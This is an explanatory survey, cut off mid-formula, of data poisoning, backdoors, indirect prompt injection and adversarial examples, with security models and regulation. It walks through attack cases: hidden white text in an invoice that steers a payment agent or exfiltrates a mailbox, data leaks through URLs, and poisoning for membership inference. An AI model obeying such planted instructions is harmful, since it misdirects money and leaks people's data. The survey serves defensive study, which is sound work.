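# Data as an attack surface: poisoned training data, instructions hidden in documents, and inputs that people and models read differently

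## Background: how data reaches a model and how an attacker can use it

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Its developers train it on text, images and code, and once it is in use it also takes in users' questions, attached files and web pages found by search. Strangers write most of this material, and some of them may want the model to misbehave. In computer security, a system's *attack surface* is all the points where an outsider can affect it. For an AI model, that includes every piece of data it learns from or reads.

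Three kinds of attack use incoming data to steer a model, unlike a data leak, in which data gets out. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that a model processes for someone else, such as an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, often an image, chosen to change the model's output while a person notices little or nothing.

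### Training

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI models, computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A large language model has billions of them, and they start out random. In *pretraining*, the longest stage, the training software takes a stretch of text, withholds the last word and has the model assign a probability to every word that might come next. It then compares those probabilities with the withheld word. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes this procedure step by step. The size of the error is called the *loss*. An algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next stretch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the withheld word is the correct answer.

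The units are really *tokens*, the pieces, often parts of words, into which software splits text before a language model processes it. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. (This is the pretraining objective in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) with its sign reversed.) A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss; a token at one in a hundred adds 4.6. So every document in the training set pulls the parameters towards making that document more probable. A poisoned document does the same thing by the same arithmetic, and its author needs no bug in anyone's software.

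Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts the model towards answers that a separate reward model scores highly. An attacker can target either step through the data it uses.

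Training stages use very different amounts of data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with published data and code for every stage. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens of more specialised material in "midtraining". A planted document would therefore make up about sixty times as large a share of the midtraining data as of the pretraining data, but it would also be harder to slip in, because people choose the midtraining material more carefully.

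### Reading

Once a model is in ordinary use, its parameters normally stay fixed, but the content of its *context window*, the tokens it can take into account at one time, varies. Olmo 3 began with a window of 8,192 tokens, and further training extended it to about 65,000. The window has to hold everything relevant to a task, including the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents.

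According to *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), many services that accept uploaded files join the system instructions, the user's query and the file's text into a single prompt, often with no clear separation between them. Although the user sees the attachment and the question as separate, the model receives both in one sequence of tokens, where the file's sentences have the same form as the user's.

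Retrieval and agents both add text to the context window that the user did not choose. In *retrieval*, software searches a document collection or the web for relevant passages and puts them in the window. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an *agentic system* as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code around it. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools that the model calls (such as a web search, a shell command or an email client) and feeds the results back to the model, repeatedly and without a person guiding each step. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools extend the danger from harmful output to harmful actions, such as file access or a financial operation, which may finish before a human reviewer intervenes.

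### One web page, two routes

Suppose that a hobbyist keeps a page on how to descale an espresso machine, with a comment section open to anyone.

The page can enter a training set through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that repeatedly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. According to *FLUX* (2026), the archive keeps the raw HTML, a plain-text version and a file of metadata. Many developers start from the HTML instead of the plain text and do their own *extraction*, the step that turns a file, web page or image into the text or numbers that a model receives. Extraction programs differ in what they keep as content. In a test on 10,000 archive files, *FLUX* found that one popular program kept less text than its rivals. A remark in the espresso page's comment section may therefore reach one model but not another.

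The next step is filtering. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases running to the end of 2024. They dropped spam and adult sites by address, then removed documents that were too short or too long, heavy with symbols, repetitive, full of stock spam phrases or not in English. That left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, then near-copies, then long repeated passages brought the total to 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents. Finally, they sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score so they could leave out the weakest pages and repeat the best ones several times. Web text made up roughly three quarters of the pretraining mix.

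The espresso page's chances are much better than one in 26, because most of the pages removed were junk or duplicates. Little in that list would stop an original, fluent page in English, even one written by an attacker, since the filters mostly test for quality. Other pipelines check for more than quality. For example, the one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious domains and uses a model to score each document for factual accuracy and safety, among other things. Olmo 3's deduplication might even help an attacker. It keeps the most recently crawled document from each group of near-identical ones, so a doctored copy of an established page could replace the original.

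This route is slow. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, published in April 2026, used pages crawled up to October 2025, and the gap between crawl and publication was closer to a year for Olmo 3. One page can also end up in the training data of several unconnected developers, and whoever wrote it need not know which, because different training sets can draw on the same crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes small models that run on users' own devices, reports using three large training sets that all derive from Common Crawl.

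Data takes the other route when a user asks an agent how to descale the machine. The harness passes the question to the model along with a list of available tools, and the model outputs a request for a web search. The harness runs the search, fetches a page, extracts its text and places that text in the context window. The model then writes an answer or calls another tool. All this can take seconds, and the page is current, so it includes a comment that someone posted this morning. The loop itself doesn't check for quality or duplicates, though a developer can add a filter. If the comment contains a sentence telling AI assistants to do something other than explain descaling, that sentence is now a few hundred tokens away from the user's request. The attack depends on whether the model treats the sentence as part of a web page or as an order, and models get this wrong for reasons related to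 how they learn.

### The three attacks compared

| | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During training; the effects appear in later use | While the model works on a task | While the model processes the altered input |
| What the attacker must be able to write to | A source that developers collect for training | A page, email, file or tool result that the model will read | The input itself, such as an image |
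| Do the parameters change? | Yes | No | No |
| How long the effect lasts | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it | While the text is in the context window; longer if the system saves it to memory | For that input only, though the attacker can reuse it |
| What a human reviewer would see | One plausible document among billions | The instructions, if they are visible and the reviewer opens the source; otherwise often just a normal-looking answer | An image that looks ordinary |

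Of these attacks, poisoning that creates a *backdoor* is the hardest to notice afterwards. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when the input contains a certain *trigger*, such as a string of characters, a pattern in an image or a particular circumstance. Without the trigger, the model performs normally on tests.

In the second row of the table, access to the training set does not necessarily mean a break-in. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention in stating that poisoning assumes such access, but for a model trained on the web, publishing a page may be enough. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) had already noted that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new data for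 it. It is the founding paper on poisoning support vector machines, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. In its sample runs, adding one crafted example to 100 training images of handwritten digits raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Adversarial perturbations date from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who made image classifiers give wrong answers by changing pixels so slightly that people could hardly tell, and found that many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately. Their definition is still the clearest. If $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, the attacker picks a wrong label $l$ and looks for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

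$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l,$$

with every pixel of $x + r$ kept within the valid range. The smallness of $r$ is a stand-in for "a person would not notice". For text there is no equally natural measure, and attackers exploit other gaps between what a person sees on the screen and what the software passes to the model.

Indirect prompt injection came ten years later, because it needs a model that follows written instructions and also reads other people's text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They also noted the exception in the table's fourth row: if an application has a memory, an injected instruction can make the application save a copy there, which can return in later sessions.

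### Whose instructions?

People often also use "prompt injection" to mean *jailbreaking*, in which a user tries to get around the developer's rules, for example by typing a clever request to get forbidden content out of a chatbot. The user is the attacker in that case. In indirect prompt injection, the user is a victim who asked for something harmless, and the attacker may never have used the system. A company can refuse a request or close an account when its customer is the attacker, but it has no account to close when the instructions came from a stranger who emailed its customer.

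Greshake and colleagues describe a case near the border between direct and indirect attacks. A user copies a snippet from a website, the site adds extra instructions to the copied text, and the user pastes all of it into a chatbot without checking it. Although the user enters the instructions, the attack is still indirect because someone else wrote them and the user did not know they were there.

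### Attack success rate

Researchers mostly report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. Although the definition is simple, the rates are hard to interpret.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the user's summary. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts, with rates for single models between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants could test attacks privately before submitting them for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Measured against submissions, the success rate was 12.8%. The competition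 also told attackers exactly which action to aim for and showed them the conversation beforehand, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

A low success rate will not deter an attacker who can send many emails for free. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1 - (1 - p)^k$. At the best model's rate of $p = 0.5\%$, 200 tries would give an attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

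In practice, though, repeated attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card, or safety documentation, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 98% after twenty. The most likely explanation is that some of the test attacks work quickly and others hardly ever work, however often they are repeated. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts.

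So one model has success rates of 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% and 78.6%, depending on the setting, the safeguards and how long the attacker keeps trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of such rates use measurements that aren't comparable, and that conclusions about which system is safer often lack support as a result. Success rates also depend on how much the attacker knows about the defence. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designed or refined with knowledge of the defence in place, and a defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks may do far worse against someone who has studied it.

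## Protecting data from leaking and protecting a model from data

Most large organisations already run a programme to protect their data, mainly from people who should not have it. In the three attacks above, the danger comes from incoming data. Leak protection does nothing against some of these attacks but helps against others, because attackers often want to steal something once they control a model.

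### How data-loss prevention works

A privacy programme starts with an inventory of what the organisation knows about people, where it keeps the records, why it needs them and who may open them. *Data-loss prevention* (DLP) tools enforce part of the programme. They scan shared drives, mailboxes and databases for sensitive content, label what they find, and check what people and software try to send out.

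The simplest detection method is pattern matching. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and the last is a check digit computed from the other 15, so a scanner can discard about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers. For a customer database, the scanner can store short fingerprints of the real records and look for exact matches, such as a particular account number next to a particular surname. Contracts and designs have no fixed format, so the scanner compares passages with registered originals or uses a trained classifier. A document that matches gets a label such as "confidential", which stays with the file.

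The labels help determine who can open a file and where it can go. Exit checks on the mail server, the web gateway and employees' laptops can catch an email, an upload or a copy to a memory stick. Depending on the policy, the tool logs the event, warns the employee, encrypts the file or blocks the transfer.

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools can miss leaks, such as when an employee photographs a screen, rewords a document or locks it in an encrypted archive. An incoming web page or invoice contains none of the organisation's secrets, so even a DLP tool that worked perfectly would not stop it. Spam and malware filters do check incoming mail, but they mostly look for suspicious senders, links and program code, and an email can give an AI assistant instructions in polite, ordinary English without any of these.

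### Two properties that point in opposite directions

*Confidentiality* means that data reaches only those allowed to see it. *Integrity* means that nobody can improperly change data or influence what a system does with it. Computer scientists wrote formal rules for both in the 1970s. The integrity rules are the confidentiality rules with the permitted direction of data flow reversed.

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked on confidentiality for the US Department of Defense, whose computers held files at several levels of classification. Under their rules, a program $p$ with secrecy level $S(p)$ may read a file $f$ with secrecy level $S(f)$ only if $S(p) \ge S(f)$ ("no reading up"), and may write to it only if $S(p) \le S(f)$ ("no writing down"). An officer with a clearance can presumably be trusted not to publish secrets, but may unknowingly run a program with hidden code that copies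 a secret file into a public one. The second rule stops the copy even if no one knows that the program is malicious.

In 1977 Kenneth Biba applied the same structure to integrity. Let $I$ be how far people can rely on a program or file. The program may read the file only if $I(p) \le I(f)$ and write to it only if $I(p) \ge I(f)$. Confidentiality fails when information flows from a high level to a low one, but integrity fails when it flows from low to high. Information flows through both reading and writing, so both inequalities are the reverse of those for confidentiality.

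| | Bell–LaPadula (confidentiality) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden flow | From secret to public | From untrusted to trusted |
| Reading | No reading up | No reading down |
| Writing | No writing down | No writing up |
| A public web page that anyone can edit | Any program may read it | A program trusted to make payments may not read it |

The espresso page with its open comment section ranks lowest in both confidentiality and integrity, so it is the safest thing an agent could read under Bell–LaPadula and the most dangerous under Biba.

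Strict Biba rules would stop prompt injection, but they would also stop agents from reading strangers' emails, which people want them to do. A less strict version, the low-water-mark rule, lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trusted item it has read. An agent that had opened a stranger's email could still summarise but could no longer pay bills. After a morning of reading email, though, nearly everything would be at the lowest level. Secrecy systems had the opposite problem, with levels rising too high. Under a 1969 rule, a public dictionary became secret as soon as someone consulted it while writing a secret report.

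In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model closer to office practice, in which untrusted data can enter trusted records only through an approved procedure that checks it, and no one person controls every step. A clerk who matches an invoice against a purchase order before paying follows such a procedure. Some recent defences return to these ideas and track where each piece of an agent's data came from.

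### One invoice, two attacks

Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to process suppliers' invoices. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up orders, prepare payments and send email. An attacker breaks into a supplier's email account and sends a genuine-looking invoice with one extra line, in white text on a white background. The firm's clerk can't see the line, but the extraction software passes it to the model with the rest of the invoice.

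In one variant, the line tells the agent to pay into a different bank account, and the agent sends the money to the attacker. A DLP tool would detect nothing unusual, because an invoice came in and a routine payment order, with an amount and an account number, went to the firm's own bank. No customer record moved, and nothing went to an unusual address. A rule against sending account numbers to the bank would also have blocked every genuine payment. The useful controls are those that accounts departments already use against human fraudsters, such as comparing the account with the one on file and telephoning the supplier on a known number before changing it. These controls protect integrity because they test whether a stranger's data may alter a trusted record.

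In the other variant, the line tells the agent to send the whole mailbox to an outside address. This attack depends on sensitive data crossing the boundary, so an exit check can detect thousands of messages, some with customers' bank details, going to an address the firm has never used, and it may well block them. Other routes are harder to detect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes agents that put private data into the web address of a request to the attacker's server. Attackers can use the address of an image in the same way if the chat window loads images automatically. An attacker could also ask for a single password-reset email instead of the whole mailbox, which would give the exit check far less to detect.

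In both variants, the supplier has no authority over the firm's bank account or mailbox, but the agent does, and the attacker uses the agent's authority. This is why Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "confusable deputies".

### The case for putting secrecy first

There is still a strong argument for a firm to worry mainly about leaks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The theft fails if any one of them is missing. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

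It makes sense to restrict how data leaves a system, because no one knows how to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions. Willison points out that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. Ordinary code can restrict what leaves. An agent with no network access can't send data over the network, however the attack is worded, just as the rule against writing down works on malicious programs that nobody has identified. Limits on access are equally strong, since an agent that can open only the current invoice can't leak the rest of the mailbox. They also help protect integrity, because an agent without permission to make payments can't misdirect one.

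It is hard to find every way data can leave. Any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can send data out. People who connect tools from different suppliers may create a route that no single supplier could have blocked, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

A larger objection is that many injection attacks don't need to send data out. Vassilev and colleagues sort the harms from indirect prompt injection under privacy, integrity and availability (whether legitimate users can still get the service they need). Under integrity they list false summaries, hidden sources and recommendations for fraudulent products. An attacker can damage availability by giving the model a long, pointless task or telling it that it isn't allowed to use its search tool. In the Gray Swan competition's scenario with the urgent message, the user lost information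 without the attacker receiving any.

Only the privacy harms require data to leave the system, though a list of categories can't show which harms are most common or most serious. For an agent that reads confidential files and answers questions about them, controls on outgoing data are probably the best thing to fund first. An agent that makes payments, deletes things or approves them also needs checks on its actions.

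### Poisoned data that makes a model leak

The two kinds of protection also depend on each other. Cryptographers have long held that privacy requires integrity, since an attacker who can alter an encrypted message can sometimes use that ability to read it. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same holds for training data, because attackers who added their own records could learn more about other people's.

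The simplest target was *membership inference*, in which an attacker works out whether a certain record was in the training set. If the training set came from a clinic, membership alone could reveal a diagnosis. The attacker needs the original record to make as large a difference to the model as possible. Adding many copies of it backfires, because the model will then memorise the record whether or not the original was there.

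Tramèr and colleagues show how an attacker can learn with certainty, from a single query, whether an image was in the training set of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by majority vote among the $k$ most similar training examples. Suppose $k = 3$ and the target image's correct label is "cat". The attacker adds an exact copy labelled "cat", an exact copy labelled "dog", and a very slightly altered copy, also labelled "dog", to the training set, then queries the classifier with the target image. If the original was in the training set, the three nearest examples are the original and the two exact copies, and "cat" wins by two to one. If it was not, the altered copy is the third nearest example and "dog" wins.

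Mislabelled copies also work on neural networks, though less neatly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, eight such copies raised the share of members the attack identified from 7% to 59%, with false alarms held at one in a thousand.

The team also hid random six-digit numbers in a Wikipedia text collection and trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on it. To recover a number, the attacker ranked all million possibilities by the probability the model assigned them and guessed in that order. Planting 64 passages in the training data reduced the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230. This attacker could choose the text that came just before the secret, which is an unusual advantage. An attacker who knew that text but couldn't choose it, and who planted copies of it followed by zeros, cut the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5 on average.

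*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a more ordinary attacker, who contributes some examples to a fine-tuning set and later sees only the finished model's answers. Each planted example pairs a request for a question on some topic with a question on that topic. This trains the model to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data, including other contributors' questions. The attacker then requests questions on a list of topics. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open Chinese model, planting 50 examples among about 5,000 honest ones raised the share of other people's questions that the model reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%. The effect varied a lot. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same mathematical data, 100 planted examples raised the share only from 2.31% to 2.77%.

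The questions in these tests were about mathematics and coding and contained nothing personal, but the filtering results matter to any privacy team. The best of three anomaly detectors found 39% of the planted examples, and most of the examples it flagged had not been planted. A language model that checked every example for problems, including confidentiality and privacy problems, found 4%, which is unsurprising because the planted examples were harmless exercises that contained no secrets.

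Attackers who control the training process can do more than those who can only publish web pages. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which the training software increases the model's error on planted samples while training normally on everything else. This raised the probability that GPT-2 Small would produce a target secret from 0.07 to 0.92.

Privacy technology can also get in the way of integrity checks. Two hospitals might train a model together using *secure multiparty computation*, a cryptographic method that hides each hospital's records from the other, so neither can check the other's data for poison. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a dishonest partner who followed the protocol but supplied half of the training data, all with the same label. Without poisoning, an attacker who correctly identified half of the honest partner's records also wrongly flagged 24% of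 records that weren't in the training data. With poisoning, that false alarm rate fell to 3%.

### A limit on the influence of a few records

One privacy technique does protect integrity directly. In *differential privacy*, developers add random noise during training so that no single record can change the result by much. Let $D$ and $D'$ be training sets that differ in one record, $M$ the randomised training procedure, and $A$ any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every $A$,

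$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in A].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. This protects privacy because if the model would have been much the same without your record, nobody can learn much about you from the model. The inequality also limits the influence of an attacker's records, since it applies to every record.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this means for poisoning. An attacker who changes $k$ records moves from the clean set to the poisoned one in $k$ steps of one record each. Each step multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

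$$\Pr[M(D_{\text{poisoned}}) \in A] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_{\text{clean}}) \in A].$$

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) calls this property group privacy and applies it to poisoning with several records. Let $A$ be the set of models that behave as the attacker wants, and suppose that clean training would produce one of them with a probability of 0.1%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee becomes:

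| Poisoned records $k$ | Factor $e^{k}$ | Highest probability that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 100% (no protection) |
| 250 | $3.7 \times 10^{108}$ | 100% (no protection) |

So the bound is useful against one poisoned record but gives no guarantee against seven or more. At 250 records, a tiny share of a web-scale training set, the factor is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. To keep the factor at 2.7 for 250 records, developers would need $\varepsilon = 0.004$, which requires far more noise.

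Noise already reduces a model's performance at ordinary settings. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters and a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. On standard tests it performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Its guarantee is of a slightly weaker type, which adds a small constant, $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, to the right-hand side of the definition. By the same step-by-step argument, this added term also grows with $k$. It alone exceeds 1 at 13 sequences, so the two published numbers provide no guarantee for 13 or more sequences.

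It would be hard to do much better and still have a useful model, because a model has to learn facts that many of its training sequences contain. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma can generally supply such facts. If an attacker spreads a false claim over many pages, the training procedure cannot distinguish it from a true claim that many people have written down.

An attack can fail even when the bound guarantees no protection. Ma and colleagues had to poison a good number of records when they attacked two standard kinds of private learner, and they did less damage than the theory allowed. On the privacy side, Google detected no memorised training text in VaultGemma, but Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's test probably missed the sequences most at risk.

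### What official texts ask for

NIST's classification, which is voluntary guidance, distinguishes integrity from privacy more clearly than the other official texts. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. They define a privacy compromise as an unintended leak of restricted information, and use "privacy" for most of what security engineers call confidentiality. For generative models, they list backdoor poisoning under both headings. Because current defences against injection are incomplete, they suggest that designers assume some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can reach.

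*AI Data Security* (2025) is more about integrity than its title suggests. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It warns that anyone who can tamper with the data a model learns from can change the model's decisions. Much of its advice concerns provenance records, digital signatures and cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. These can prove that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that it was harmless at that point, and the guidance acknowledges that pages crawled from the web have no trusted original to compare with. Its three main risk areas are the data supply chain, poisoned data and gradual changes in incoming data, and they don't include prompt injection.

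The same guidance recommends giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so a summary of a secret file is also secret. This is a confidentiality rule in the spirit of Bell and LaPadula. The corresponding integrity rule, in the spirit of Biba, would be to trust an output no more than the least trusted thing the model read. The guidance's list of best practices doesn't include such a rule.

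Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The article does not name prompt injection, although its general wording seems broad enough to include it. A larger limitation is that the requirement applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. An agent that pays a builder's invoices would normally fall outside this category.

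The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also covers integrity, but in a narrower sense. The "integrity and confidentiality" principle in Article 5 requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss, destruction or damage. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the ongoing integrity and resilience of the systems that process personal data, and lists unauthorised alteration among the risks. Both articles are about protecting personal data, so they don't cover a document that changes a system's behaviour without affecting anyone's personal data.

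In the example of the builder's invoice, if the agent sends out a mailbox containing customers' names and bank details, the firm has a personal data breach and normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. If the agent instead pays money owed to a limited company into the wrong account, the firm may have lost more, but it has probably not broken the GDPR, because a company's bank details are not personal data. The bank details of a self-employed supplier, such as a plasterer, would be personal data.

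## What theory says about why data can steer a model

None of the three attacks needs a bug in anyone's code, so the explanation must be in what a model computes and how training sets its parameters. Adversarial perturbations have several competing explanations. For poisoning, there are exact theorems about very simple models and a plausible argument about large ones. There is much less theory about indirect prompt injection.

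### Defining an adversarial example

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Most later researchers set a limit on the change and ask whether any wrong label lies within it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use this version. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class $c$ for input $x$, and let $c^*$ be the correct class. A perturbation $\delta$ is a successful attack if

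$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual limit allows each number to change by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight brightness steps out of 255. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.)

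A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Researchers cannot try them all, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

The definition doesn't require the altered image to still show the same thing, which matters when $\varepsilon$ is large. Someone who turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 hasn't fooled a classifier that answers "8". The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) handles this by comparing the learned classifier with a second one that is always right. If both are linear, an input has an adversarial example whenever it lies further from the true boundary between the classes than from the learned one.

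### Many small changes that add up

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the score $w \cdot x$ is positive. A perturbation changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every input the full distance, up or down according to the sign of its weight:

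$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose that all 3,072 weights have size 0.01. By choosing the sign of each change, an attacker can move the score by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical movement is $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.017$. The attacker gets 55 times the effect from changes of the same size at every pixel. Changing each number by about four brightness steps would be enough to flip an image with a score of 0.5.

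If the weights keep their size, the gap widens as the number of inputs grows. Four times as many inputs make the chosen change four times as effective, but the random one only twice as effective. This is why a classifier can label grainy photographs correctly and still fail under attack. It is also why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of their crafted images. Networks trained with random noise did about as badly (86.2% and 90.4%, for two kinds of noise). Training on crafted images cut the error to 17.9%.

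Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that the linear attack would therefore work on them too. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes the slope of the loss $J$ with respect to each input number and moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

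$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The method needs one gradient calculation and no search. It worked on every kind of network they tried, including a large photo classifier that failed when they changed a picture by roughly the smallest step an image file can record.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear account of adversarial examples. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the paper's method finds every crease along a straight line between two inputs. Even small perturbations crossed many creases, and those in the attack direction crossed more than random ones did. A photograph and its adversarial version lay on different flat pieces, whereas the linear account predicts that they share one.

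That rules out the literal claim that a network is linear around each input. The arithmetic can still hold, because the output rises steadily across many linear pieces if most of them slope the same way. But Salvatore and colleagues also point out that attacks that recompute the slope after each small step do better than the one-step method, whereas they would gain nothing on a truly linear function. The linear argument probably explains why inputs with thousands of numbers are so vulnerable, but it leaves much of the behaviour of actual networks unexplained.

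*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why an attack made for one network often works on another. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so that activating one slightly activates others, and an attacker can exploit the overlap. In small artificial networks, the attacks that a gradient search found closely matched the ones this theory predicts. The share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. The paper presents such overlap as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, so other causes may also contribute in the same network. Another well-known explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

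### The images that a network labels "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. If the region it labels "cat" extends through nearly all of that space, every photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network labels "cat".

They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for class $c$ as the set of all inputs that it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence:

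$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of input values. To draw a sample from it, they start with an image of random noise, change the image slightly in the direction that most raises the network's confidence in "cat", reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat until the confidence passes 90%.

Strictly speaking, any such set has all $D$ dimensions. A network's output varies continuously, so an image with 95% confidence stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. What Salvatore and colleagues measure is an effective dimension, the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially. Their main measure is the *participation ratio*,

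$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

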